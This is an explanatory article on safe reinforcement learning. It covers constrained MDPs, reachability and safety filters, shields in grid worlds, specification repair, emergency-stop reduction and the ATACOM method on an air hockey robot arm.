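# Safe reinforcement learning with fewer hand-written safety rules

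## What safety rules do in reinforcement learning, and what they cost

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that lead to high reward. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the joint angles of a robot, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward, that measures how well the task is going. The agent's policy is the function, usually a neural network, that chooses an action based on what the agent observes. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent also has to explore by trying actions whose outcomes it cannot yet predict, because it would never find better actions if it only repeated those it had already tried.

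In a simulator, a bad attempt does no real damage. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credit simulators with most of reinforcement learning's successes and expect training to move onto real systems wherever no simulator is good enough. On a real system, an exploring agent can break a gearbox or injure someone. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to prevent this, and many of its methods rely on rules that engineers write by hand. These rules take work to get right, and a cautious rule also forbids some safe and useful behaviour.

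### Reward and cost

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward function. A policy π then has an expected discounted reward

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t, E stands for the average over all the runs the policy may produce, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

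A designer could build safety into the reward by subtracting a penalty for dangerous behaviour. Ray and colleagues see two problems with this. Nobody can check before training which penalty corresponds to the desired level of safety: too small a penalty yields an unsafe agent, and too large a penalty may yield an agent that learns nothing at all. And even a penalty that produces a safe policy in the end gives no protection along the way. They propose to standardise instead on the constrained Markov decision process, which keeps safety apart from the task. It adds a cost function, for example 1 at every step in which a robot arm strikes a person and 0 otherwise, and a limit h that a person chooses. The problem becomes

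maximise J(π), subject to C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ h

where cₜ is the cost at step t. A condition of this kind, which the agent's behaviour must meet and which stands separately from the reward, is a constraint. A problem may have several, each with its own cost function and limit.

Choosing h means deciding how much performance to give up for safety. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) points out that a loose limit may fail to keep the agent safe, and a limit of zero can ruin the reward. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) describes the budgeted Markov decision process, in which the agent learns a policy for a whole range of limits and the user picks a limit after seeing how much reward the agent can get at each level of risk.

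### A limit on the average and a limit at every step

The limit h applies to an average over many runs. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, h is 0.1, and there is no discounting, a policy that collides in one run out of ten satisfies the constraint. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of an industrial process with a maximum temperature, where the constraint keeps the expected cost of overheating low but does not prohibit any single case of it. Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, to the expected cost, so a policy that is certain to collide at that step would meet a limit of 0.01.

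A chance constraint is stricter, requiring that a whole run stay free of failure with at least a given probability, say 99%. A hard constraint requires that the cost stay within its bound at every step. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) stresses the difference because many algorithms for constrained problems control only the expected cost. For some tasks, the average is the wrong quantity to control. In an example from *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023), a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. One early release breaks the glass, even if the robot released it safely in other runs.

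On paper, setting h to zero closes the gap, since a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it practically never occurs. In practice it has not been enough: Zhao and colleagues report that standard constrained algorithms fail to reach zero violations even with the limit at zero. (A violation is an event in which the agent breaks a constraint or enters a state that counts as a failure.)

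### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

A constraint on the finished policy does not restrict the many intermediate policies the agent runs during training. Zhao and colleagues divide methods by whether they aim for safety after training or during it. The first group lets the agent explore freely and steers it with learned penalties. These methods need less prior knowledge, and the agent sees more of the environment, including its dangerous parts, which tends to raise its final reward. The second group requires every intermediate policy to comply. These methods either start from detailed knowledge of the machine or begin with a policy known to be safe and widen its range only as evidence comes in, so exploration is slower and narrower.

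Falls during training hardly matter in a simulator, but they damage a real robot. An evaluation that reports only the final policy therefore omits the harm done during training. Ray and colleagues ask for three numbers: the final policy's reward, its cost, and the average cost per step over the whole of training. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues would also count violations of each constraint separately, because a single total may not show which limit the agent keeps breaking.

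### The point of no return

Most safety rules start from a failure set, the states that are themselves failures, such as a robot lying on the ground. Forbidding only those states is not enough. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The unsafe set contains the failure set and every other state from which the agent can no longer avoid failure. Control engineers also call the unsafe set the backward reachable tube (*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, 2025).

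The name reflects the calculation, which works backwards from failure. Let g(x) be the distance between state x and the failure set, with negative values inside it. Engineers then look for a function V that satisfies

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over actions u of V(next state after u) }

V(x) is the closest the system will come to failure from state x if it acts as well as possible. A state is unsafe if V is negative there, because no sequence of actions can avoid failure. To allow for wind or an inexact model, the calculation assumes the worst disturbance within a stated bound. The usual solvers compute V on a grid of states, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables. A four-legged robot with twelve joints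 has at least 24 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint.

For a simple machine, the unsafe set can be worked out with school physics. Suppose a cart travels at up to 2 m/s on a straight track that leads to a wall. It brakes at b = 2 m/s², and it fails if it reaches the wall while still moving. At speed v the cart needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which is 1 m at top speed and 0.25 m at 1 m/s. The unsafe set contains every state where the wall is nearer than the cart's stopping distance. A charging socket lies 0.5 m from the wall, and the cart approaches it at 1 m/s.

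An engineer might write a simple rule that brakes the cart whenever the wall is within 1 m. This is safe, because the cart never needs more than 1 m to stop. But if the cart approaches at 1 m/s, the rule stops it 0.75 m from the wall and holds it there, 0.25 m short of the socket, so the agent can't learn to dock however long it trains.

The alternative rule brakes when the distance to the wall falls to v²/(2b). At 1 m/s, it acts only 0.25 m from the wall, well past the socket, so the agent can start braking at 0.75 m and stop at the socket without triggering the rule.

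The braking rule restricts the cart less, but it depends on a correct value of b. Suppose the floor is wet and the true braking rate is 1 m/s². At 1 m/s the cart needs 0.5 m to stop, but the rule allows only 0.25 m, so the cart hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s. The one-metre rule would have stopped it with half a metre to spare. The one-metre rule also contains a model, though a cruder one. It fails on the wet floor at 2 m/s, when the cart needs 2 m to stop.

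Both rules are safety filters, run-time components that check a policy's proposed action and change it when needed. A shield is a safety filter computed from a model of the environment and a formal safety requirement. If the model is correct, the braking rule is also the least restrictive filter possible, because it overrides only actions that would immediately take the cart into the unsafe set. Hsu and colleagues show that with a filter of this kind, the agent can explore without regard to safety and still reach the highest reward that any safe policy could achieve. Nobody can compute such a filter for most robots of practical interest, so engineers settle for a smaller permitted region, which gives the agent less freedom.

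### What people have to supply

The cart needed several pieces of human knowledge. In general, a person may have to provide up to five things, and safety methods differ mainly in which ones they require.

| What a person supplies | In the cart example |
|---|---|
| The failure set | Reaching the wall while still moving |
| A model of the dynamics | Top speed, braking rate |
| The boundary at which to intervene | 1 m, or v²/(2b) |
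| A fallback controller | Full braking |
| Labelled data | None, since the braking rate is known |

The failure set is often the easiest item to specify, although if a method tolerates some failure, a person must also say how much. The model of the dynamics may be a set of equations, a simulator that engineers can run but not look inside, or a network fitted to recorded data. Derajić notes that a filter's guarantee is only as reliable as its model, its assumptions about uncertainty and the safe region it uses. Zhao and colleagues find that methods that assume less apply to more kinds of machine but offer weaker guarantees, or none.

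An engineer can derive the boundary from the model, as with v²/(2b), or set it by hand, as with the one-metre line. Its required position depends on the fallback controller. A fallback that brakes at only 1 m/s² doubles every stopping distance, so the filter must step in earlier. Hsu and colleagues describe the same effect for filters in general. Full braking works for a cart, but a walking robot that stops moving its legs may fall over. It may need a recovery policy, a separate controller that takes over near danger and brings the system back to a safe state.

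Labelled data can substitute for knowledge that nobody has written down. If no one knew the braking rate, someone could record many approaches to the wall and mark which ones ended in a collision. An agent can use such records to learn a safety critic, a function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure later. However, someone has to produce the failures to record them. Demonstrations of safe behaviour and records of a person stopping the agent are also labels, and they take human time to produce.

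### Measuring how much freedom is left

The agent's loss of freedom can be measured, just as damage can. The intervention rate is the share of time steps in which a filter, a recovery policy or a person overrides the agent. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks a version of it, the rate at which the fallback acts in each episode, along with violations and reward. The intervention rate depends on the agent as much as on the filter, so it needs careful interpretation. An agent that has learned to stay far from a strict boundary will have a low rate, even though the boundary is as restrictive as before.

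Permissiveness is how much of the safe behaviour a mechanism allows. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares filters by the set of states in which each leaves the proposed action unchanged. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, instead measured the share of an agent's actions that a filter allows. On a simulated drone delivery task, with an agent trained for reward alone, a filter that tolerated no risk of a crash allowed 20.7% of the actions. The most permissive of their safe filters allowed 25.9% when the drone could crash with a probability of up to 5%, and 65.6% at up to 20%. Most of the increase required a level of risk that few operators would accept. The share also depends on the agent. The same zero-risk filter allowed 55.4% of the actions of a second agent, which had learned to prefer safe choices.

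When the requirement is zero risk, a filter can be safe without interfering with any safe policy. Heck and colleagues prove that no filter can do this in general once some risk is acceptable. In their counterexample, the agent is sent to one of two places with equal probability, and each place offers a harmless action and a fatal one. The permitted probability of failure is one half, so a policy that takes the fatal action in only one place stays within the limit, while a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the agent proposes the fatal action in one place, that run doesn't show what it would have done in the other. Blocking the action interferes with a policy that takes it only there and so respects the limit, but allowing it in both places lets through the policy that always fails.

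Intervention rate and permissiveness describe what the filter does, not whether the task was completed. Task success measures completion, and it should be reported with the share of runs that end safely but unfinished. Under the one-metre rule, all of the cart's runs end this way. Real machines have behaved similarly. Hsu and colleagues recall the "freezing robot" problem in early robots that moved among people, and prototype self-driving cars that took the highway off-ramp after failing to find a safe gap to merge.

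### Why the rules are hard to write

With the cart, an engineer knows what counts as failure and can derive the rest. Operators of real systems often cannot list their constraints. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that in many cases operators take safety limits for granted and never specify them. Old logs are a poor substitute because violations are likely to be very rare in them. A well-run plant has years of records from the middle of its safe range but almost none from near the limits that a safety rule must define.

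The main objection to constrained reinforcement learning is that a person who can get the reward function wrong can also get the cost function wrong, so the constraint only moves the problem from one function to the other. Ray and colleagues accept that cost functions need careful design, but reply that an agent can learn them from human data, just as it can learn a reward. They also expect learned constraints to be easier to reuse than learned rewards. A rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product helps little with the next.

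## Grid worlds with a shield computed from a model

A grid world is a simulated floor of square tiles on which an agent moves one tile at a time. Its states are few enough for a computer to list them all, so engineers can supply a complete model and calculate the risk of every action before training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed computing a shield from a formal safety requirement and running it while the agent learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version for environments with chance events, where some risk may be unavoidable.

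Few reinforcement learning projects have used shields, partly because building one required expertise in formal methods. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a Python library, which automates most of the work of building a shield, and demonstrates it on MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds.

### Computing the shield

In one of these worlds, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava. On slippery, tilted tiles, it slips in the direction of the tilt with probability 0.1. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 if it falls into the lava.

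The shield is computed from a model of the world, a Markov decision process written in the PRISM modelling language. The model includes only what affects safety, which keeps it small. For MiniGridSafe worlds, the software generates this model automatically.

The safety property takes one line: `Pmin=? [F "AgentLava"]`. The F stands for "finally", and the line asks for the lowest probability, over all policies, that the agent ever ends up in the lava. Call this probability p(s) when the agent starts from state s. The software then computes the risk of each action a in each state s:

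risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

The sum is over every possible next state s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The risk is therefore the probability of ending in the lava if the agent takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards.

The engineer also picks a threshold δ. Before each move, the shield blocks every action with a risk above δ. If that would block every action, it allows only the least risky ones.

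A simplified lava world shows what the threshold does. Three slippery rows separate a firm floor from the lava. On a slippery row, a move goes as intended with probability 0.9 and slides the agent one row towards the lava with probability 0.1. Even under the safest policy, the probability of ending in the lava is 0.11 from the row beside the lava, 0.012 from the middle row and 0.0012 from the row beside the floor.

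| Move | Risk | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the firm floor onto the far row | 0.0012 | allowed | blocked |
| Sideways along the far row | 0.0023 | allowed | blocked |
| From the far row to the middle row | 0.0122 | blocked | blocked |

The looser threshold lets the agent walk along the far row, while the stricter one keeps it off all the slippery tiles. If the only route to the goal ran along the far row, the stricter threshold would make the task impossible.

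Pranger and Könighofer trained agents on the actual lava world with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and without a shield, and averaged five runs of each. Under both thresholds, the agent earned a high reward early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. The few falls under the shields are consistent with the method, since a threshold above zero permits some risk. The experiment gives less evidence of how much the stricter threshold hinders the agent, because the paper describes the two shields' results together and notes only that the threshold determines how far from the lava the agent must stay.

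Removing actions in advance requires a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of actions. The library also offers a shield that lets the agent choose any action and replaces unsafe choices with safe ones. This works with any algorithm, but it can bias learning because the agent proposes one action and sees the result of another.

### What the guarantee depends on

As with the cart's braking rule, the guarantee holds only if the model is right. Suppose the true probability of slipping in the simplified lava world is 0.2 instead of 0.1. The risk of stepping onto the far row is then 0.0118, almost ten times the computed value and above the looser threshold, but the shield would still allow the step.

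A shield with zero tolerance needs less information. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the requirement is never to enter a bad state, the model only has to include every transition that can happen. It may also include some that cannot, and the probabilities do not matter. The same approach covers unpredictable opponents. In a second MiniGridSafe world, an adversary patrols the grid, and the software computes the shield as if the adversary always made the worst possible move for the agent.

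Outside MiniGridSafe, an engineer has to write the model by hand and decide which details of the environment it can omit. The engineer also has to write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model, and an error there makes the shield look up the risk for the wrong state. People specify the safety property and the threshold in every case. The software stores each state separately, which limits it to small state spaces.

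### How a shield can speed up learning

Many of the actions a shield blocks would only have ended the episode. Carr and colleagues studied six grid tasks in which the agent cannot see its exact state and earns most of its reward at the end. In one of them, a maze with traps, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps. With a shield, it cannot crash and reaches the exit after about 47 steps on average. The shielded learner therefore finds the reward early and can learn from it.

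Averaged over the six tasks, unshielded agents failed in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while shielded agents never failed. Carr and colleagues also tested whether the shield could be temporary. When they removed it abruptly after 1,000 episodes, the agents failed 1,867 times during training and 502 times afterwards. When they phased it out gradually, the counts fell to 27 and 5. An overcautious shield could therefore be used only early in training, if a few failures are tolerable.

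Shielding also helped in other experiments. In the world with the patrolling adversary, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture, while the shielded one quickly learned to reach the goal. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested agents on the computer game Snake. An agent that trained and played with a shield won 96 of 100 games, while an unshielded agent won 54.

In one of the six grid tasks, however, the shield seldom had anything to block, and the agent learned only slightly better with it. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) tested a shield that the software builds during training. The shielded agents usually needed about as many episodes as unshielded ones to reach similar performance, but much more computing time.

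### Why a limit on each action does not limit the total risk

With a threshold of 0.01, the shield in the simplified lava world allows sideways moves along the far row. Each move has a probability of about 0.0011 of starting a slide that ends in the lava before the agent can climb back. Over a hundred sideways moves, the probability of ending in the lava rises to about 0.1, ten times the threshold. This happens because the risk of each move is calculated as if the agent will play safe afterwards, but the agent makes another risky move instead.

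Heck and colleagues give a smaller example. An agent makes two choices in a row, each between a safe action and one that fails with probability 0.1, and then faces an unavoidable 0.1 chance of failure. Suppose the overall limit is 0.2. One risky action brings the total failure probability to 0.19, so a shield that checks each action separately against a threshold of 0.2 allows the risky action both times. An agent that takes both risky actions fails with probability 0.271, which is over the limit.

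The same thing happened in their experiments with a common type of shield, which limits how much risk an action may add to the lowest achievable risk. In a task about managing a device's battery, where the permitted failure probability was 1%, the shield allowed every action of a reward-seeking agent, which then failed with probability 47.9%.

In the two-choice example, the shield can allow the risky action at the second choice if the agent played safe at the first, but must block it otherwise. A shield that uses only the current state cannot distinguish these cases, so it either blocks too much or permits too much risk. Shields therefore generally need memory to be both safe and permissive.

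Heck and colleagues build such a shield from records of the actions the agent proposed and the history before each one. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and add the recorded choices one at a time. After each addition, they compute the highest failure probability any agent could reach under the enlarged shield and keep the addition only if this stays within the limit. The result depends on the order of the records, because an early addition can raise the failure probability enough that a more useful later one would exceed the limit.

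In a corridor with slippery tiles and a pit, with a limit of 10%, the shield with memory allowed 20.2% of the reward-seeking agent's actions, while a shield built in the same way but without memory allowed 2.0%. On the drone delivery task with a limit of 20%, the shield with memory allowed 65.6% and the memoryless one 23.9%. On the battery task with a limit of 5%, however, the memoryless shield allowed more of a random agent's actions, 98.9% against 84.1% with memory. Without memory, one recorded choice covers every visit to the same state, so the shield can generalise from fewer records.

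These shields gain permissiveness without reducing what people have to specify, since they still require the complete model with all its probabilities.

### Estimating the probabilities during training

Engineers often know which transitions are possible in an environment but not how probable each one is. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that needs only the possible transitions. It counts how often each outcome follows each action, and every 1,000 episodes it estimates the probabilities from these counts and computes a new shield.

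Early risk estimates are based on little data, so the method uses ranges. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10% figure and allows it.

The robust choice can stop the agent from collecting the data that would narrow the range. If the agent has hardly tried an action, its range is wide, so the shield blocks it and the range stays wide. The agent may then settle on the first acceptable route it finds. To avoid this, the agent chooses at random from all actions in 5% of its steps, including actions the shield would block. This makes training less safe in exchange for better estimates. When agents explored only the actions the shield allowed, they missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

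The cost of not knowing the probabilities was clearest in a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can drag it in:

| Agent | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Shield from estimated probabilities | 8.27 | about 4% |

The estimated shield was about as safe as the exact one, but the agent earned less than half as much reward under it. On an aircraft collision task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit. For most of that training, no action seemed safe enough, so the shield fell back on the least risky ones.

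People still also have to choose how many steps ahead the shield looks. In another task, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. The more rewarding road carries a small risk of failure at each step. When the shield looked 75 or fewer steps ahead, the agent took the risky road and failed in 40.1% of episodes. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead, it steered the agent to the safe road and the failures stopped.

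Some newer methods replace the model with a safety critic. *ProSh* (2025) gives formal guarantees that depend on how accurate its learned critic is, so they are hardest to rely on early in training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. In simulated city navigation, its agents trained considerably more safely than agents whose shield checked only one step ahead, and did the task equally well.

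### Repairing the rules when an assumption fails

Estimating probabilities does not help when something happens that the model ruled out. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case with specifications in a logic called GR(1). A GR(1) specification has assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system must meet while those assumptions hold.

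One example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must switch on after the water gets high and switch off after methane appears, because the pump could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees contradict each other, and the shield has no defined behaviour.

A monitor pauses the agent when such an event occurs. A program then weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened, and a second program checks whether the system can still meet its guarantees. If it cannot, the first program weakens a guarantee as well. For the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane.

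Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a mine where the assumption held and tested them in one where it did not. A fixed shield that enforced both guarantees succeeded throughout training but failed every test. The repairing shield succeeded in both training and testing. In the tests, it overrode 19% of the agent's actions, while the fixed shield overrode 40%. With the repairing shield, the agent earned a reward of −765, better than the −1,018 earned by a fixed controller computed from the repaired rules.

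An agent succeeds in these tests if it complies with the repaired rules, which allow the water to keep rising while methane is present. Someone also had to judge that an explosion is worse than a flood, because the logic alone permits weakening either guarantee.

The second example is Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. The original rules assume that the submarine loses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the tests the loss doubled once oxygen fell to 48 of 64 units. The repair kept the rule against running out of oxygen and dropped the requirement to reach divers at the two deepest of four levels. With the repaired shield, the agent never ran out of oxygen and scored 58.8, while with the unchanged shield it ran out in every test. The agent scored 75.6 with a shield that engineers had corrected in advance, so some of the lost reward came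 from discovering the problem late.

The Seaquest repair deleted an assumption that faster oxygen loss would never begin. The full specification already contained a rule for the faster loss, so the repair did not have to discover it. The specification has seventeen assumptions, covering details such as how the submarine moves and when it refills its oxygen. Repair saves engineers from rewriting a specification after it fails, but they still have to write the first version.

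### Reducing emergency stops

A shield that keeps its guarantee can still make a robot awkward to work with, because it may intervene by stopping the robot suddenly. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) addresses this problem for robots that move continuously, whose states cannot all be listed. Its shield instead predicts every position that the robot and nearby people could reach over the next moments. It assumes that there are limits on how people can move and that a stationary robot is safe.

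Each of the agent's actions lasts several short control steps. At every control step, the original shield checks whether the robot could continue for one more step and then brake to a stop with no possible collision. If not, the robot brakes immediately, even partway through an action.

Thumm and colleagues added a check that runs before an action starts. It covers the entire action and the braking that follows. If a collision is possible, the software changes the action in one of two ways. Proactive replacement tries random alternatives until one passes the check. Proactive projection moves the robot's target to a nearby point that it can reach without a collision. The original shield keeps running underneath, so the guarantee does not depend on the new check.

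In a simulated task where a six-jointed arm reached for targets near a moving person, the original shield triggered an emergency stop in 2.5% of the agent's steps. Replacement and projection each cut this to about 0.25%. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it slightly. In simpler navigation tasks, projection worked better because random replacement often failed to find an action that passed the safety check.

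The usual alternative was to subtract a penalty from the reward for every intervention. In one of the navigation tasks, a penalty of 0.01 made no difference, while a penalty of 0.1 made the agent put avoiding interventions above everything else and do the task far worse.

The tenfold drop was only in emergency stops. The software still overrides the agent whenever it replaces or projects an action, and an intervention rate that included these overrides would have fallen by less. The robot moved more smoothly, but the agent did not necessarily gain more freedom to act.

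## An air hockey robot that learns inside hand-derived constraints

In a grid world, a shield can remove unsafe actions from a short list, but a robot arm's actions can't be listed because each joint can move at any speed within a range. In *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Tateo and colleagues (2021) reshape the whole range so that any action the agent picks keeps the robot within its limits. They call the method ATACOM, for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold".

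The main test is air hockey, where a robot arm slides a mallet across a table to hit a puck into the opponent's goal. The arm has to swing fast just above a surface it could crash into. But the table doesn't move and engineers know the arm's exact shape, so they can write most of the physical dangers as formulas.

### From a limit to a set of safe actions

Engineers first write each limit as a function k of the robot's state s, with k(s) ≤ 0 wherever the state is safe. The function must be differentiable, because the method needs to know how fast each movement uses up the remaining room. A slack variable μ, which cannot be negative, then turns the inequality into an equality:

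k(s) + μ = 0

The slack is the room left before the limit. All the pairs of state and slack that satisfy the equation form a smooth surface called the constraint manifold. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), a plain-language account by the method's inventors, compares this surface to a sphere. A point that always moves tangentially to a sphere stays on it, and a robot likewise stays within its limits if its state and slack change only in directions tangent to the manifold.

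To find those directions, engineers need a model of how commands move the robot. The method assumes the form ṡ = f(s) + G(s)uₛ, where ṡ is the rate at which the state changes, uₛ is the command to the robot, f is the change that would happen without any command, and G is the effect of the command. The slack changes at the rate α(μ)u_μ, where u_μ is an artificial command and α is a function that shrinks to zero as the room runs out. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, give the complete command as

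[uₛ, u_μ] = −J⁺ψ − λJ⁺c + Bu

Here c = k(s) + μ is the error in the equality, ψ is the rate at which the robot's existing motion moves it towards the limits, and J describes how commands change c. The pseudo-inverse J⁺ converts a desired change in c into the smallest command that produces it. The columns of B are the tangent directions, and u is the agent's action. The first term cancels any drift towards a limit, the second pulls the robot back if it has strayed, and the third carries out the agent's action as far as the limits allow.

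The agent can use any standard learning algorithm and start with no skill. Engineers don't have to supply a recovery policy or a safe initial policy.

### A point on a circle and a point near a wall

Suppose a point must stay on a circle with a radius of 1 m, and the agent controls its velocity. This limit, x² + y² = 1, is already an equality, so it needs no slack. The error is c = x² + y² − 1, the tangent direction is (−y, x), and the command becomes

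(ẋ, ẏ) = u · (−y, x) − λc · (x, y) / (2(x² + y²))

The agent picks a single number, u, which sets its speed around the circle. At the point (1, 0) it can move up or down but not in or out.

This would work perfectly if the command changed continuously. With a computer that issues 50 commands per second, the point moves in a straight line between commands. At 1 m/s, each step moves the point 2 cm along the tangent and ends 0.2 mm outside the circle. Without the correction term, the point would be 1 cm outside after one second. With λ = 10, the correction holds the error at about 1 mm, and with 500 commands per second the error falls to about 0.1 mm. Small violations remain in any digital controller. When Liu and colleagues varied the time step in a simulated arm, shorter steps gave smaller violations. With 20-millisecond steps, the correction made up most of the command and the agent learned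 poorly.

With an inequality constraint, the agent can still move in every direction but loses speed near the limit. If a point moves straight towards a wall at distance μ and the commanded speed is u, the point's actual speed is u · α/√(1 + α²). A common choice is α = exp(βμ) − 1, where engineers set β.

| Distance to the wall | Actual speed, β = 2 | Actual speed, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.99 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
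| 0.5 m | 0.86 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.22 m/s | 0.86 m/s |
| 0.01 m | 0.02 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

The agent's commanded speed is 1 m/s in every row. A high β gives the agent more freedom, but it makes the permitted speed change so abruptly near the wall that the controller must run at a higher rate. In a simulated task with a fixed obstacle, Liu and colleagues recorded no collisions under any setting, but under the most cautious one the robot failed to reach its target in time.

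Real machines also have momentum, so changing their acceleration does not change their position immediately. Engineers therefore replace k(s) ≤ 0 with a condition that also limits the speed of approach, ζ(k(s)) + k̇(s) ≤ 0, where k̇ is the rate of change of k and ζ is an increasing function chosen to suit the machine's brakes. If ζ doubles its input, the cart that brakes at 2 m/s² may travel at 2 m/s when it is 1 m from the wall, but staying within the condition from there would require braking at 4 m/s². If ζ leaves its input unchanged, the brakes are strong enough, but at 2 m/s the cart has to start slowing 2 m from the wall, although it could stop in 1 m. Liu and colleagues describe designing constraints that account for such limits as an open problem.

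### What the engineers wrote down

For a seven-jointed KUKA arm, the 2024 experiments used 21 constraints:

| Limit | Constraints | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Each joint stays within its range | 14 | The joint limits |
| The mallet stays at table height | 2 | The table's height, the arm's geometry |
| The mallet stays within the table's edges | 3 | The table's position and size, the arm's geometry |
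| The elbow and wrist stay clear of the table | 2 | The table's height, the arm's geometry |

Engineers supplied the geometry through the arm's kinematics, the equations that convert joint angles into positions in space. They also supplied a tracking controller, which turns the joint speeds that ATACOM outputs into motor torques. They did not have to record crashes or label data.

### Results in simulation

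In 2021, Liu and colleagues compared ATACOM with two alternatives on a simpler arm with three joints. One agent had no constraints, and the other used SafeLayer, which first explores freely to learn how actions affect the constraints. The ATACOM agent learned best and had the smallest violations. SafeLayer failed to learn the limits on joint speed, and the constraints it did learn were too restrictive for a good policy. ATACOM had a large advantage, however, because it received the exact constraints and a perfect model of the arm.

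The later experiments with the seven-jointed arm tested the effect of an inaccurate model. Liu and colleagues set the arm's top speed in ATACOM to values from 50% to 150% of the true one. When the value was too low, the arm generally had fewer violations but hit the puck more slowly. When it was too high, ATACOM commanded speeds the arm could not reach, and the resulting errors led to more violations. With the correct value, the arm broke a constraint in 0.1% of training episodes. Liu and colleagues attribute these violations mainly to the control rate of 50 commands per second and to imperfect tracking.

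They also compared ATACOM with control barrier functions, a standard technique that solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the safe action closest to the proposed one. On a simulated drone, ATACOM was safer and handled random disturbances better. It also took less computing time per step, but this saved only about seven minutes in a five-hour training run.

### A day of practice on the real arm

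An agent trained in simulation scored with 87% of its simulated shots but only 12% of its shots on the real table. It still hit the puck hard, but the real arm and puck moved a little differently than in simulation, and a small error in direction is enough to make a shot miss. Training from scratch on the real arm would have taken more than 100 hours, so Liu and colleagues let the agent trained in simulation continue learning on the real arm.

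They first ran the existing policy for 100 episodes and used the data to retrain the agent's value function (its estimate of future reward), because the one learned in simulation was badly wrong on the real table. The agent then trained for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back after each shot.

| Controller on the real table | Shots scored | Average puck speed |
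|---|---|---|
| Conventional planning program | 30% | 1.23 m/s |
| Agent before practice | 12% | 0.97 m/s |
| Agent after 3,000 episodes | 71% | 0.97 m/s |

Much of the gain came from the agent adapting to uneven airflow through the table, which nobody had modelled. The airflow pushed the puck off course, mostly on the right-hand side, and the planning program did not adapt to it. However, the two had slightly different goals, because the planner was built to maximise puck speed, while the agent's reward gave speed only a small bonus.

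After 500 episodes, the agent performed worse than when it started. A safety method that relied on the policy to choose safe actions could have failed during this period, but ATACOM's constraints do not depend on how good the policy is. In the evaluations, held every 500 episodes, the largest violation stayed close to zero.

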